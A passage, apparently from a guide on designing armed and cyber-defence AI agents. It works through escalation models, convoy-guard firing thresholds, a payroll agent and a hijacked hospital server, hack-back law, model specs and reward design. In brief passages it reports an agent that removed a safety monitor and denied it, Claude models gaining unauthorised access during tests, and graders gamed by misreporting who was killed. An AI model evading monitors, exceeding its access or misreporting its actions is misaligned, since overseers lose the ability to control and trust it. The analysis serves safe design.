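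At 20 percent, holding fire is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so A waits. At 60 percent, holding fire is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so A strikes. B can work this out and does better by striking too, even if B would have preferred peace, and both then get 0.

Schelling found that small risks don't grow as each side worries about the other's worries, if both sides know the risks and calculate correctly. Either the risk from one side is high enough to make both strike, or neither does.

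The risks can grow when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. If A thinks an attack has become more likely, it will act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. That makes A more dangerous to B, which may lower its own standard of evidence in response. An agent that raises its estimated base rate of attacks after every scare, as Bayes' rule may require, could lower its standard without anyone intending it. Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence, but Schelling points out that neither can easily see what standard the other is using. Inspectors could read the threshold in an AI agent's code, but its owner could change it overnight.

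Baliga and Sjöström (2011) show in *The Hobbesian Trap* that fear can also spread when neither side knows how aggressive the other is. Suppose attacking costs each side some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and each side knows only its own cost. Striking a side that holds fire brings a gain of 5, while a side that holds fire and gets hit loses 105. The 5 percent of sides with costs below 5 will attack whatever the other side does. Because of them, sides with costs up to 10 do better to attack as well, which gives sides with costs up to 15 a reason to attack, and so on until every side attacks.

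If the loss from being hit first is 55 instead of 105, the process stops with only 10 percent attacking. Armour or a spare escort vehicle may therefore do more to prevent a needless fight than a faster gun.

### Signals and slower triggers

Messages can help, but a promise of peace proves little because an aggressor would make the same promise. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each side says either "Hawk" or "Dove" before acting. Fairly tough sides, which mainly want to match what the other does, say "Hawk", while the most peaceful sides and the real aggressors say "Dove". Two "Hawk" messages lead to peace because no real aggressor sends one, and one of each leads to fighting. After two "Dove" messages, the peaceful sides hold fire because they know they aren't facing a fairly tough side, whose fear would have spread to them. If real aggressors are rare enough, peace is almost certain.

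That code would be unsuitable for two armed robots on a public road. A more practical signal is one that would put an attacker at a disadvantage, such as turning the gun away or backing off while the other side watches.

A slower trigger makes striking first less attractive. In Schelling's game, if a surprise attack by either side works only half the time, each can tolerate a 75 percent risk from the other instead of 50 percent. A side can even benefit from slowing only its own trigger. Suppose the risk from B is 60 percent, but A's gun visibly takes so long to arm that A can never surprise B. A then gains nothing by striking, so it holds fire, B no longer needs to strike in self-defence, and both do better than if they had fought.

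The delay is a disadvantage when the other party is a bomber instead of a nervous guard, because a gun that takes ten seconds to arm may be useless against a car that arrives in eight. The agent should therefore use the slower trigger only when it meets another armed guard who can see the delay. If it can't tell whether it faces a guard or a bomber, moving away helps in both cases.

A third party can also start the fight. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström study an extremist who influences two sides through public messages. If each side answers aggression with aggression, a hawkish extremist can make both more likely to attack. If each side instead backs down when the other is aggressive, the hawkish extremist can't manipulate them. An agent that withdraws when it hears gunfire is harder for a provocateur to manipulate than one that shoots back at the nearest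 armed vehicle. Before returning fire, the agent should have evidence that the vehicle it is targeting fired the shot.

### When two automated defenders meet

Suppose states A and B have each sent armed, unmanned underwater vehicles to patrol, and the two groups meet just outside A's waters. Neither state planned for its vehicles to encounter another unmanned system.

| What the vehicles do | The rule behind it |
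|---|---|
| A's vehicles move closer and scan B's with active sonar | Collect information about unknown craft |
| B's vehicles jam the sonar | Jam any opponent's active sonar |
| A's vehicles fire warning shots near the source | Treat jamming as hostile |
| B's vehicles fire missiles and sink A's | Fire at anything that shoots towards them |

Each rule might have looked reasonable to the people who approved it, yet the vehicles escalate from sonar to missiles without anyone in either government deciding to fight. Leys compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading programs cut the Dow Jones share index by about 10 percent in minutes. Leys also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million. Unlike a wrong price, a missile strike can't be undone. In 2020, Leys knew of no such incident between autonomous weapons.

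The designers could have interrupted the sequence in several places. A's vehicles could have backed away from the jamming, which hurt nobody, or sent another kind of warning before shooting. A warning shot works only if the other side understands it, and B's designers had designed their vehicles to treat one as an attack. Leys's rule that unmanned swarms should take the first hit would also have prevented the sinking, since the warning shots missed. The rule would help less if B's vehicles were guarding a crewed ship, because it has an exception for human life.

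A simple limit is to bar the convoy's guard from answering another machine with a more dangerous measure than the one it faces, unless people are in danger. If another guard flashes a light, the convoy's guard may flash back or turn away, but it may not fire a warning shot. Testers should run it against other companies' guards as well as copies of itself, especially if a language model controls it, since such models have sometimes escalated simulated crises.

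Speed makes these limits more important. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could make leaders fear losing a war quickly and so encourage them to strike early. But it also suggests that such systems could give leaders more time, since better surveillance could reassure them that no surprise attack is under way.

### Whether to publish the rule

*Strategic Classification* argues that secrecy isn't a robust defence against people who exploit a rule, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from results, though it accepts that good performance may sometimes require secrecy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that hiding a rule leads people to try to learn it and then exploit it anyway. An insurgent group could send ordinary drivers past the convoy and note which ones trigger the light. If a fleet uses one rule everywhere, the group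 has many chances to do this.

Secrecy can also make behaviour harder to interpret. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each rule counts 90 percent as much as the one after it, the decision-maker can make roughly ten times as many mistakes in the worst cases as with a published rule. The model covers decisions such as college admissions, where the decision-maker learns after each case whether it was right. A guard may never learn whether a driver who turned away was dangerous, so the exact multiple doesn't apply there.

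Whether publishing the rule helps the convoy depends on what drivers must do to avoid being shot. Suppose the agent fires when it sees all three signs, and force always works. Suppose also that a public campaign reduces the share of harmless drivers who ignore the light from 20 to 5 percent. If drivers only have to slow down, suppose attackers learn to do it too, and only 45 percent of them now ignore the light. If drivers must stop 150 metres away, suppose 90 percent of attackers still ignore the light, and those who obey cannot attack.

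| Rule | Innocent people killed | Protected people killed | Weighted harm at k = 1 | Weighted harm at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, drivers must slow down | 24 | 195 | 219 | 314 |
| Published, drivers must slow down | 6 | 297 | 303 | 327 |
| Published, drivers must stop | 6 | 157 | 163 | 187 |

Publishing a rule that attackers can cheaply obey spares 18 innocent people but costs about 103 lives in the convoy. Publishing the stopping rule is better for both groups. Keeping the stopping rule secret would protect the convoy equally well but kill 24 innocent people instead of six. (A queue of stopped cars could become a target itself, so the convoy should not keep drivers waiting long.)

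The owner doesn't have to publish everything. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies how much partial but truthful information to release, and *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) models defenders who combine visible and hidden security measures. Fairness requires telling drivers what the light means and how to stay safe anyway, but they don't need to know where the cameras have blind spots or how the software weighs a lane change. Independent inspectors should see those details, or the owner could use secrecy to hide a bad rule.

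It may also help not to reveal whether a particular convoy is armed. Baliga and Sjöström describe a country whose neighbour may be greedy or fearful. A greedy neighbour attacks if it thinks the country is weak, and a fearful one attacks if it thinks the country has dangerous weapons. Suppose the greedy neighbour attacks only if it thinks the chance that the country is armed is below 30 percent, and the fearful one only if it thinks the chance is above 60 percent. If the country keeps the chance at 40 percent and reveals nothing, neither attacks. Similarly, uncertainty about whether a convoy is armed might deter robbers without leading a nervous militia to ambush it. The policy fails if the militia would attack at a lower probability than it takes to deter the robbers.

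### What to randomise

Randomly varying a defence can make it harder to exploit, even when opponents know the odds. If one barrier vehicle protects two equally valuable convoys on a fixed rota, an observer can always attack the unprotected one. If its owner instead tosses a coin each morning to decide which convoy to protect, even an attacker who knows this has a 50 percent chance of meeting the barrier, whichever convoy they choose.

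Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, analyse systems of this kind that plan police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and assign air marshals to flights. They ask whether a defender should choose different odds if attackers may not be able to observe them. In a large class of these games, the odds that work best against an attacker who has studied them are also a best choice against one who hasn't. The main condition is that a patrol able to cover several targets could also cover only some of them. The result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as a group with two cars might. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) likewise finds that openness about random choices can help a decision-maker by giving it more influence over how people respond.

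The convoy can randomise its route, the position of its escort vehicle and which cars it stops for a closer look, but it should not randomise whom it shoots. Occasionally firing at cars just below the threshold could deter some attacks by making it less safe for attackers to stay there. But each such shot would do more expected harm than holding fire, and if two harmless drivers behaved identically, one could be shot and the other spared because of a random number. Random inspections also make it risky for attackers to stay just below the threshold, and a harmless driver who gets picked loses only a few minutes.

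## Apply the steps to an agent that defends a computer network

A company runs payroll software for other organisations and stores their employees' bank details. A hospital's server normally connects once a day to upload staff hours. At two in the morning, the company's AI security agent sees that server deleting the company's backups. Criminals have hijacked the server, and nobody at the hospital has noticed. The agent can block the server's traffic, disconnect the company's own systems, alert the hospital, or break into the server and disable it.

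The company is the principal and the hospital is the apparent attacker. The hospital's server really is doing damage, so the hospital is more like the careful driver whose brakes have failed than the family in a speeding car. But if the traffic only seems to come from the hospital, the hospital is a misidentified bystander, and disabling its server could harm patients without stopping the deletions.

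Most security alarms are false. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that only 5.8 percent of AI-related alerts were genuine risks. Other kinds of alert will have different rates, but an agent that treated every alert as an attack would usually be wrong.

### Why the sender is hard to identify

Internet traffic carries the numerical address (IP address) it supposedly came from. Even a correct address may not show who is responsible, because criminals often work through hijacked machines. One network of such machines, the Necurs botnet, had infected more than nine million computers, according to Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network*. The hospital's server may be only the last in a chain of hijacked machines.

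A sender can also forge the address. This works best in a flood of junk traffic, where the attacker doesn't need a reply. It is much harder when the attacker has to log in and issue commands, because the replies go to the forged address. Only someone who had logged in could delete the backup files, so the hospital's address is probably real. In some floods, though, the attacker sends requests to uninvolved servers under the victim's address, and their replies swamp the victim. An agent that struck back would hit servers that had only replied to forged requests.

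Many people may also share one address. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of a large company that delivers web content worldwide. They found that less than 2 percent of active addresses in IPv4, the older address system, carried more than 40 percent of the traffic. Internet providers share addresses among customers because IPv4 has too few of them, and the shortage is worst in poorer countries.

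Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users* that customers of Cloudflare, which protects websites, limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others. Yet automated programs sent an average of 7 percent of the traffic from shared addresses, against 13.1 percent from others. A thousand people behind one address can look like one person making far too many requests. A rule that counts requests per address therefore treats users in Africa and South Asia worse, because more of them share addresses, even though nobody intended it.

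Before blocking an address, an agent can check whether many households share it. Hsu and colleagues developed a method that needs only the number of requests per hour. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly with day and night. The method classifies an address as massively shared if its strongest cycle is daily and three simple waves reproduce at least 70 percent of the variation in hourly requests. In the researchers' tests, groups of 75 or more subscribers consistently met both criteria.

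Some attackers plant evidence against someone else. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* notes that perpetrators can shift the blame and that investigating a cyberattack often takes longer than investigating a conventional one. The payroll agent doesn't have time to investigate, but it can stop the deletions by blocking the traffic, since it only has to know that the traffic is harmful. Before disabling the server, it would have to know that the server is the true source, who owns it and what else it does.

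A digital emblem could help with the last two. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) describes one the Red Cross is testing, a cryptographic certificate that marks computers belonging to medical services and other protected bodies. A hijacked server would still carry the certificate, which would warn the agent that patients might depend on the machine but wouldn't show that its traffic was safe. The article also warns that a defensive agent trained by trial and error could learn to pose as the Red Cross, because attackers tend to leave the Red Cross alone. Such impersonation is illegal in war even if the operators never intended it.

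### What each response costs and who pays

The four responses run from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Response | What it takes to undo it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert the hospital** | An apology, if the alarm was false | Hospital staff, who lose some time |
| **Block the server's traffic** | Removing the block, which takes seconds | The hospital and anyone who shares its address |
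| **Disconnect the company's own systems** | Reconnecting them, perhaps after hours of checks | The company and its customers |
| **Disable the hospital's server** | Rebuilding it, though harm to a patient may be permanent | The hospital and its patients |

Disconnecting the company's systems is harder to undo than blocking the address, but it mainly disrupts the company, which the agent is protecting. If thousands of people share the address, the company should often accept that disruption rather than impose it on strangers.

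Suppose the attack would cost the company $1 million. A block would cost the hospital $2,000 in delayed paperwork, disconnecting would cost the company $40,000, and disabling the server would cost the hospital $50,000. Suppose the agent also applies the harm weight to money, counting the hospital's losses five times. The hospital is innocent whether or not its server is attacking, so its losses count in both cases. A response that stops the attack is better than doing nothing if the probability of an attack is above the response's weighted cost divided by $1 million. The threshold is 1 percent for the block, 4 percent for disconnecting and 25 percent for disabling the server.

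At 5.8 percent, the agent should block the traffic. If further evidence raised the probability to 95 percent, that would seem to justify disabling the server too, had the agent not already blocked the traffic. But if the block prevents 98 percent of the damage, only $20,000 is still at stake, and disabling the server would do $250,000 of weighted harm. The agent shouldn't disable it, even if it is certain of the attack and counts the hospital's losses only once. Shielding the convoy weakened the case for firing in the same way.

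In the payroll case, the agent should therefore block the server, suspend the account it used and take the remaining backups offline. It should then have someone phone the hospital, since the criminals may be reading the hospital's email. The block should expire after an hour or so unless the agent finds a reason to renew it, because a reversible measure can otherwise last for months if nobody remembers it.

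### When blocking and disconnecting are not enough

These measures sometimes fail. If the criminals have already copied the bank details to the hospital's server, a block won't get them back. Disabling the server might stop the criminals from passing the data on, but they may have other copies, so the agent could damage a hospital without protecting anyone. The hospital can take its own server offline without breaking it, so the agent has good reason to call the hospital before doing anything else to the server.

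A large flood of traffic can fill the company's connection before it reaches any filter the agent controls. The company's internet provider can usually drop the traffic upstream, so the owner should arrange this in advance.

Blocking a connection can also do irreversible harm if somebody needs it urgently. Suppose the company delivered blood-test results instead of payslips. The agent could restore the connection in seconds, but a surgeon might have needed a result while it was blocked. When malicious software disabled hospital computers in 2017, British hospitals cancelled surgeries, and hospitals in Virginia and Pennsylvania turned patients away (Pangrazzi, 2021). For a customer like this, the agent should refuse commands that delete or copy files in bulk but let staff keep reading results. If the principal were a hospital, disconnecting its own systems could be equally dangerous.

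The case is hardest when the hijacked server is attacking other people. The company can protect itself by blocking the server, but those people may have no defence. Disabling the server could help them, and the argument for doing so is strongest if lives are at risk and neither the hospital nor its internet provider answers. A software agent is still badly placed to decide, because it can't see from outside whether the server schedules appointments or runs equipment on a ward. It should pass the case to a human who can reach the police, the provider or a court.

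### Microsoft and No-IP, 2014

A defender who goes to court can still act carelessly. In June 2014, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a service that gives a device a fixed name even when its numerical address keeps changing. Microsoft wanted to stop two families of malicious software that it had detected 7.4 million times in a year, and the criminals were using No-IP to keep track of infected computers. It did not tell No-IP about the request. *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (Boscovich, 2014) reports that the court agreed on 26 June. Microsoft planned to divert the harmful traffic to its own servers and let all other traffic through.

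When Microsoft took over on 30 June, nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Microsoft had aimed at 18,472 names, according to Silicon UK, or 22,000 by No-IP's count. By either count, it cut off more than 200 uninvolved names for each one it suspected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the seizure "99.6% overbroad".

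Microsoft seems to have identified most of its targets well enough, but it failed when it carried out the plan. No-IP says Microsoft misconfigured its servers, which could not answer the billions of queries a day that No-IP normally handled. Microsoft acknowledged a "technical error". It returned 22 domains on 2 July and the last on 3 July, but *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users were offline for nearly a week.

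Some of the harm continued after the names came back. In a press release, No-IP (2014) quoted a student whose newly published app stopped working. Users left bad reviews, and the app's ratings had not recovered. Another customer could not check on an ageing father through the family's security cameras. Nothing in the release suggests that the father came to harm, but a fall during those days might have gone unnoticed.

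The seizure had benefits too. The security company Kaspersky said in *Gone fubar* that the seizure had affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups it was tracking. Microsoft argued that No-IP had ignored numerous reports of abuse, but No-IP replied that one email or call to its abuse team would have been enough.

The settlement partly supports No-IP. In it, Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly helped the criminals and had acted immediately once it saw the evidence. The two companies agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. Alerting the owner therefore achieved the seizure's purpose, although No-IP may have acted faster because Microsoft had already sued.

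The judge had heard only from Microsoft, so nobody had described the harm that restraining No-IP could cause. The order, which Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* quotes, found that "immediate and irreparable harm" would follow unless the court restrained No-IP. EFF accepts that Microsoft had a reason to hide the case from the criminals, but sees no reason to hide it from No-IP, which could have told the court how many innocent users it had and how much traffic to expect.

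Microsoft still uses this route. In a June 2026 case, it obtained a temporary restraining order over domains and asked the court to have their content preserved until the case ends (Microsoft, 2026). Preserving the content makes a mistake easier to reverse. An AI agent can take a similar precaution by trying a large block on 1 percent of traffic first and removing it automatically if the number of legitimate users starts to fall.

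People planned the No-IP seizure without an AI agent. There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI defensive agent harmed a third party. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) covers "rogue" agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, but links those cases to tests of advanced cyber models. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. Agents that act alone are already on sale, including one that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts (SecurityInfoWatch, *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response*, 2026). If such an agent wrongly locks someone out, that person may see only a failed login and never learn the cause.

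### The law on striking back

A company may generally block traffic to its own systems. But the main American and British computer-crime statutes make it an offence to access or damage someone else's computer without authorisation, and neither has a general exception for victims who strike back. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence, so the company could not simply blame its agent there.

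International law gives a company no right to strike back. The Tallinn Manual, written by independent experts and not binding on states, is the fullest account of how that law applies online. *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, by the manual's director (Schmitt, 2017), explains that Sony had no right of its own to hack back after a hack, which the United States attributed to North Korea, damaged its computers. The American government could have responded itself. It could also have authorised Sony to act for it, but would then have been responsible for what Sony did.

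States have more options, and the consequences of hitting the wrong party depend on which one they use.

| Ground for responding | When a state may use it | If the state is wrong about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Countermeasure** | Another state has broken international law against it | It has broken the law itself, even if its mistake was reasonable |
| **Self-defence** | An armed attack is imminent or under way | It has a defence if its conclusion was reasonable |
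| **Plea of necessity** | An essential interest is in grave and imminent peril, and nothing else will protect it | It may act without knowing the attacker, but may not put another state in similar peril |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop breaking the law. *Scenario 21*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes a mistaken countermeasure. State A disables part of State B's power-grid control system and plants convincing evidence against State C. B's intelligence service confirms the false lead, and B retaliates by causing power cuts across C. B is responsible for those power cuts, even though A deceived it. A is responsible for its attack on B, but C cannot hold A responsible for the power cuts.

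If A's operation had been grave enough to count as an armed attack, B would only have had to show that its conclusion was reasonable. Schmitt explains that countermeasures permit acts that are normally unlawful, so other states should not have to bear the risk of mistakes. But failing to act against an armed attack can do so much harm, he says, that the law tolerates reasonable mistakes.

This fits the arithmetic of the action threshold, since a defender who has more to lose may act on weaker evidence. But it also helps a deceiver. The graver the attack that A fakes, the more readily the law excuses B for hitting C, so a state that wants two rivals to fight has a reason to fake an armed attack. (The reasonableness standard for autonomous weapons has the same weakness.)

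Even in self-defence, a state may not use force while its passive defences are stopping the attack. It may strike first only if it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. If a block works, there is therefore no legal case for force and little practical reason for it.

The payroll company should hold its agent to the stricter standard for countermeasures and pay for any harm the agent does to an uninvolved machine, however reasonable the mistake. Losing payroll data is serious but much less so than an armed attack, and the company can choose measures that mostly affect its own operations. If the hospital is abroad and doesn't answer, the company can ask its own government to notify the hospital's government. The manual's due diligence rule requires a state that learns of a seriously harmful operation from its territory to take every reasonable step to stop it.

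## Write the priorities down and train the agent to follow them

After the owner chooses a harm weight, a minimum certainty and a plan for when the radio is silent, someone has to build those choices into the agent. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models face a broader version of this problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the priorities they want their models to follow.

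### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mainly on values and the reasons for them. A commentary in Lawfare explains that these values inform how Claude responds to a situation but don't dictate exactly what it does. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent for its GPT models, contains more principles and rules of action. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

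Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how many people it would affect. Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive step, because stopping to ask a human is most likely to be worth the delay then. OpenAI asks its models to control the side effects of their actions and tell people about those effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI has moved this principle down from "root" level, which users cannot override, to a level where they can.

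One root-level instruction requires GPT to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An armed guard badly needs this instruction, because a guard that mistakes a real road for a drill could kill people. Mowshowitz objects that the instruction should cover all effects, not just side effects. His objection is serious for the convoy, because the deaths of the two people in the car are the direct effect of the shot.

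OpenAI also wants its models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider foreseeable consequences and the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic adds a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These limit what Claude does but don't oblige it to stop others from doing the same, so Claude can always comply by declining to act. A guard given prohibitions of this kind could let four people die without breaking any of them.

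OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the other values. GPT should consider what people would want on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as their actual decision. A guard that followed this rule could not fire just because it was sure its passengers would have approved.

Both companies want their models to accept correction and shutdown. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new Spec has a section on this, under which models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring. So neither company gives a model a reason to kill to keep itself running. But a guard that lets its owner switch it off may still have to protect the people behind it by resisting a bomber who tries to blow it up.

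### What the documents leave undecided

Neither company wrote its document for an armed guard or set a harm weight or an action threshold for lethal force. Anthropic's document covers only its mainline, general-access models. Faithfulness to the four passengers is a reason to fire, and minimising harm to the two strangers is a reason to hold back, but the five values don't determine how many strangers' deaths would be too many. They also don't determine whether the guard should protect third parties or what it should do when nobody answers a request.

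The owner's document should include hard worked cases. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new Spec because, in many of its examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. An example in which the guard spares a parked school bus would have the same fault. A more useful example is a car that shows all three signs but has its hazard lights flashing, or the same car after the escort vehicle has moved into its path.

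Writing down how things could go wrong also helps. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions as sources of risk. The new list combines the first two as failures originating with GPT and adds manipulation by third parties. Mowshowitz would keep goals and errors separate, and the guard's owner should too. A better sensor will help if the agent shot a family because it misread their speed, but not if it read the speed correctly and didn't care about the family. Manipulation also belongs on the list, since an opponent may pay a teenager to race at the convoy.

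A written priority is weak evidence of what a model will do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Four ways to encode a priority

The designer can check each shot against fixed prohibitions, assign a penalty to each kind of error, cap the rate of mistaken attacks, or write principles and let the agent apply them.

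The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues developed the best-known version of the fixed check in the late 2000s. One part of the machine proposes an action, and a separate part, the "ethical governor", compares it with prohibitions and obligations drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon can fire only if an obligation requires force and no prohibition applies. In one simulation, the governor stopped an aircraft from attacking enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

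An engineer can read and test such a rule, and it holds whatever the rest of the machine has learned. It typically fails when a target is mislabelled. The simulated aircraft was given the information that the people below were fighters, which the convoy's guard lacks. If the guard's software labels a family car as an attacker, the shot may pass every check. A governor can also leave gaps. If it controls only the gun, the agent can still ask another vehicle to ram the car. Under OpenAI's new Spec, models should not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, but a governor still has to cover the steering and the radio.

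With a weighted loss, the designer gives each error a number. For the convoy, a missed attack has a loss of 4 and a mistaken attack has a loss of 2k. Training that minimises the average loss should produce an agent that fires above the action threshold and adjusts when the odds change. The typical failure is that the designer leaves something out of the loss, so the agent gives it no weight. If the loss covers only the people in the two vehicles, the agent will ignore a cyclist behind the car.

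The designer might instead set a cap, having the training program teach the agent to stop as many attacks as possible while firing on at most 1 percent of harmless cars. The program can do this with a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls while it stays below. The table compares three of these methods over 10,000 approaches, on the convoy's road and on a quieter one.

| Method | One attack in 100: innocent people killed | One attack in 100: protected people saved | One attack in 1,000: innocent people killed | One attack in 1,000: protected people saved |
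|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition on firing without all three signs** | 24 | 205 | 24 | 21 |
| **Weighted loss at k = 5** | 24 | 205 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cap of 1 percent of harmless cars** | 198 | 342 | 200 | 34 |

Only the weighted loss adjusts for the quieter road, and only if the agent knows the local base rate. The cap lets the agent fire after two signs on both roads, since exactly 1 percent of harmless cars show both. This implies a limit on the harm weight, k, that nobody chose, because firing at cars that ignore the warning but don't change lanes makes sense only if k is below about 0.8 on the convoy's road and about 0.08 on the quiet one.

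If a designer instead caps the average share of shots that hit harmless people, say at 20 percent, the agent can offset risky shots with safer ones. After firing at 100 cars that were each 98 percent likely to be attacking, it could fire at 36 more that were each only 30 percent likely to be attacking and still expect to meet the cap. A separate minimum probability for each shot would prevent this.

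Written principles leave the most to the agent's judgment. The developer describes the priorities in prose, trains the model on documents and examples that apply them, and relies on it to reason about each case. This approach is attractive because nobody can list every case in advance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives this as a reason for teaching values, so that models can use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. A guard with good judgment might spare a car with flashing hazard lights on the road to the hospital, even if no rule mentioned hazard lights or the hospital road.

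An agent that can reason its way to exceptions can talk itself into bad ones. During security tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But protecting a convoy is also a narrow task, and an agent trained to value success at it has a motive to conclude that a car it is unsure about is a threat.

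### What the agent learns from a one-sided reward

Much of an AI agent's training is trial and error. The agent meets a simulated car, fires or holds back, and receives a score from a program called a grader. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely.

Suppose the designer wants a loyal guard and subtracts one point for each death in the convoy, with no other penalty. If the probability of an attack is p, holding fire has an expected score of −4p, and firing has a score of 0. Firing is better whenever

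4p > 0

which is true for any probability above zero. The designer has set k to 0 without meaning to, so the action threshold is 0 as well and the agent fires at every car. Nothing in training would correct it, because no simulated approach exists in which firing scores worse than holding back.

A small penalty for using the gun barely helps. If the agent loses 0.01 points per shot, it fires whenever the chance that a driver is an attacker exceeds 0.25 percent. It would still shoot a driver who set off the alarm and then slowed down for the warning light, since about 2 percent of such drivers are attackers. The opposite mistake is to penalise only the deaths of innocent people in cars. An agent trained that way never fires, so the gun is useless.

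Even a balanced reward fails if attacks are much more common in the simulation than on the real road. Real attacks are rare, and only about 63 of 10,000 cars show all three signs, so a designer may fill the simulation with attackers to give the agent more practice. If half the simulated cars are attacking, the probability of an attack after the alarm alone is 95 percent. That is well above the 71 percent threshold at k = 5, so the agent learns to fire on the alarm alone, which was the worst of the four rules compared earlier. On the real road, the probability of an attack after the same alarm is 16 percent. The designer can correct for this by giving each simulated harmless car 99 times the weight of an attacking one.

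The grader also needs accurate data on who was in the car. If it relies on the agent's report, an agent can raise its score by describing the dead as bombers. The simulator determines who is in every car it creates, so the grader should get this data from the simulator.

### Penalties for side effects

No designer can list every harm, so researchers have tried to penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It penalises an action for ruling out situations that the agent could still have brought about if it had done nothing. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer bring about any future in which that vase is intact.

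Alexander Turner and colleagues followed with attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. In simplified form, the penalty for an action a is

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could expect to do on goal i afterwards. The bars mean that a gain in ability counts as much as a loss, partly to discourage the agent from gathering power.

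To apply both ideas to the convoy, suppose there are six goals, each for one of the six people to get home alive. Suppose also that force always works and that a bomber who isn't shot dies in the explosion. The figures are for a car with all three signs.

| | Fire | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty for all changes, as in attainable utility preservation** | 3.62 | 0 |
| **Penalty for losses only, as in relative reachability** | 0.38 | 0 |
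| **Expected deaths of people who threaten no one** | 0.38 | 3.25 |

Both methods compare an action with doing nothing, so doing nothing always gets a penalty of zero, whatever the agent allows to happen. Holding fire therefore gets no penalty, though it leads to more than eight times as many expected innocent deaths as firing. Under a penalty for all changes, even rescuing the four counts as a side effect.

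A task reward for saving the convoy can give the agent the missing reason to act. Suppose the designer subtracts λ times the penalty from that reward. If the penalty is for losses, the agent follows the earlier threshold, with λ in place of k. If the penalty is for all changes, the agent never fires once λ reaches 1. But if the car is heading for a crowd at a bus stop and the designer left the crowd out of the reward, the agent has no reason to help.

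The designer could instead compare the outcome with the starting situation, so that deaths the agent allows would count. But the agent would then have a reason to stop anyone from making permanent changes, such as a farmer felling a tree beside the road. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent had never acted is worse still. The four passengers are dead in that world, so an agent that had saved them could reduce a penalty on all changes by letting them die afterwards. Turner's method avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

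These penalties are more useful for smaller harms that the designer forgot, such as a crushed fence or a blocked well. They don't weight harm to a driver more heavily than damage to a fence unless someone sets them to, so the deaths of strangers should have their own term in the loss.

### Training the agent to ask

An agent can learn to ask a human if its training includes asking as a third action with its own expected harm. Suppose that asking about a car causes c units of harm on average, through delay and the reviewer's errors. The agent should ask when c is less than the expected harm of firing and also less than the expected harm of holding back. At k = 5, with force that always works, the expected harm is 10(1 − p) for firing and 4p for holding back.

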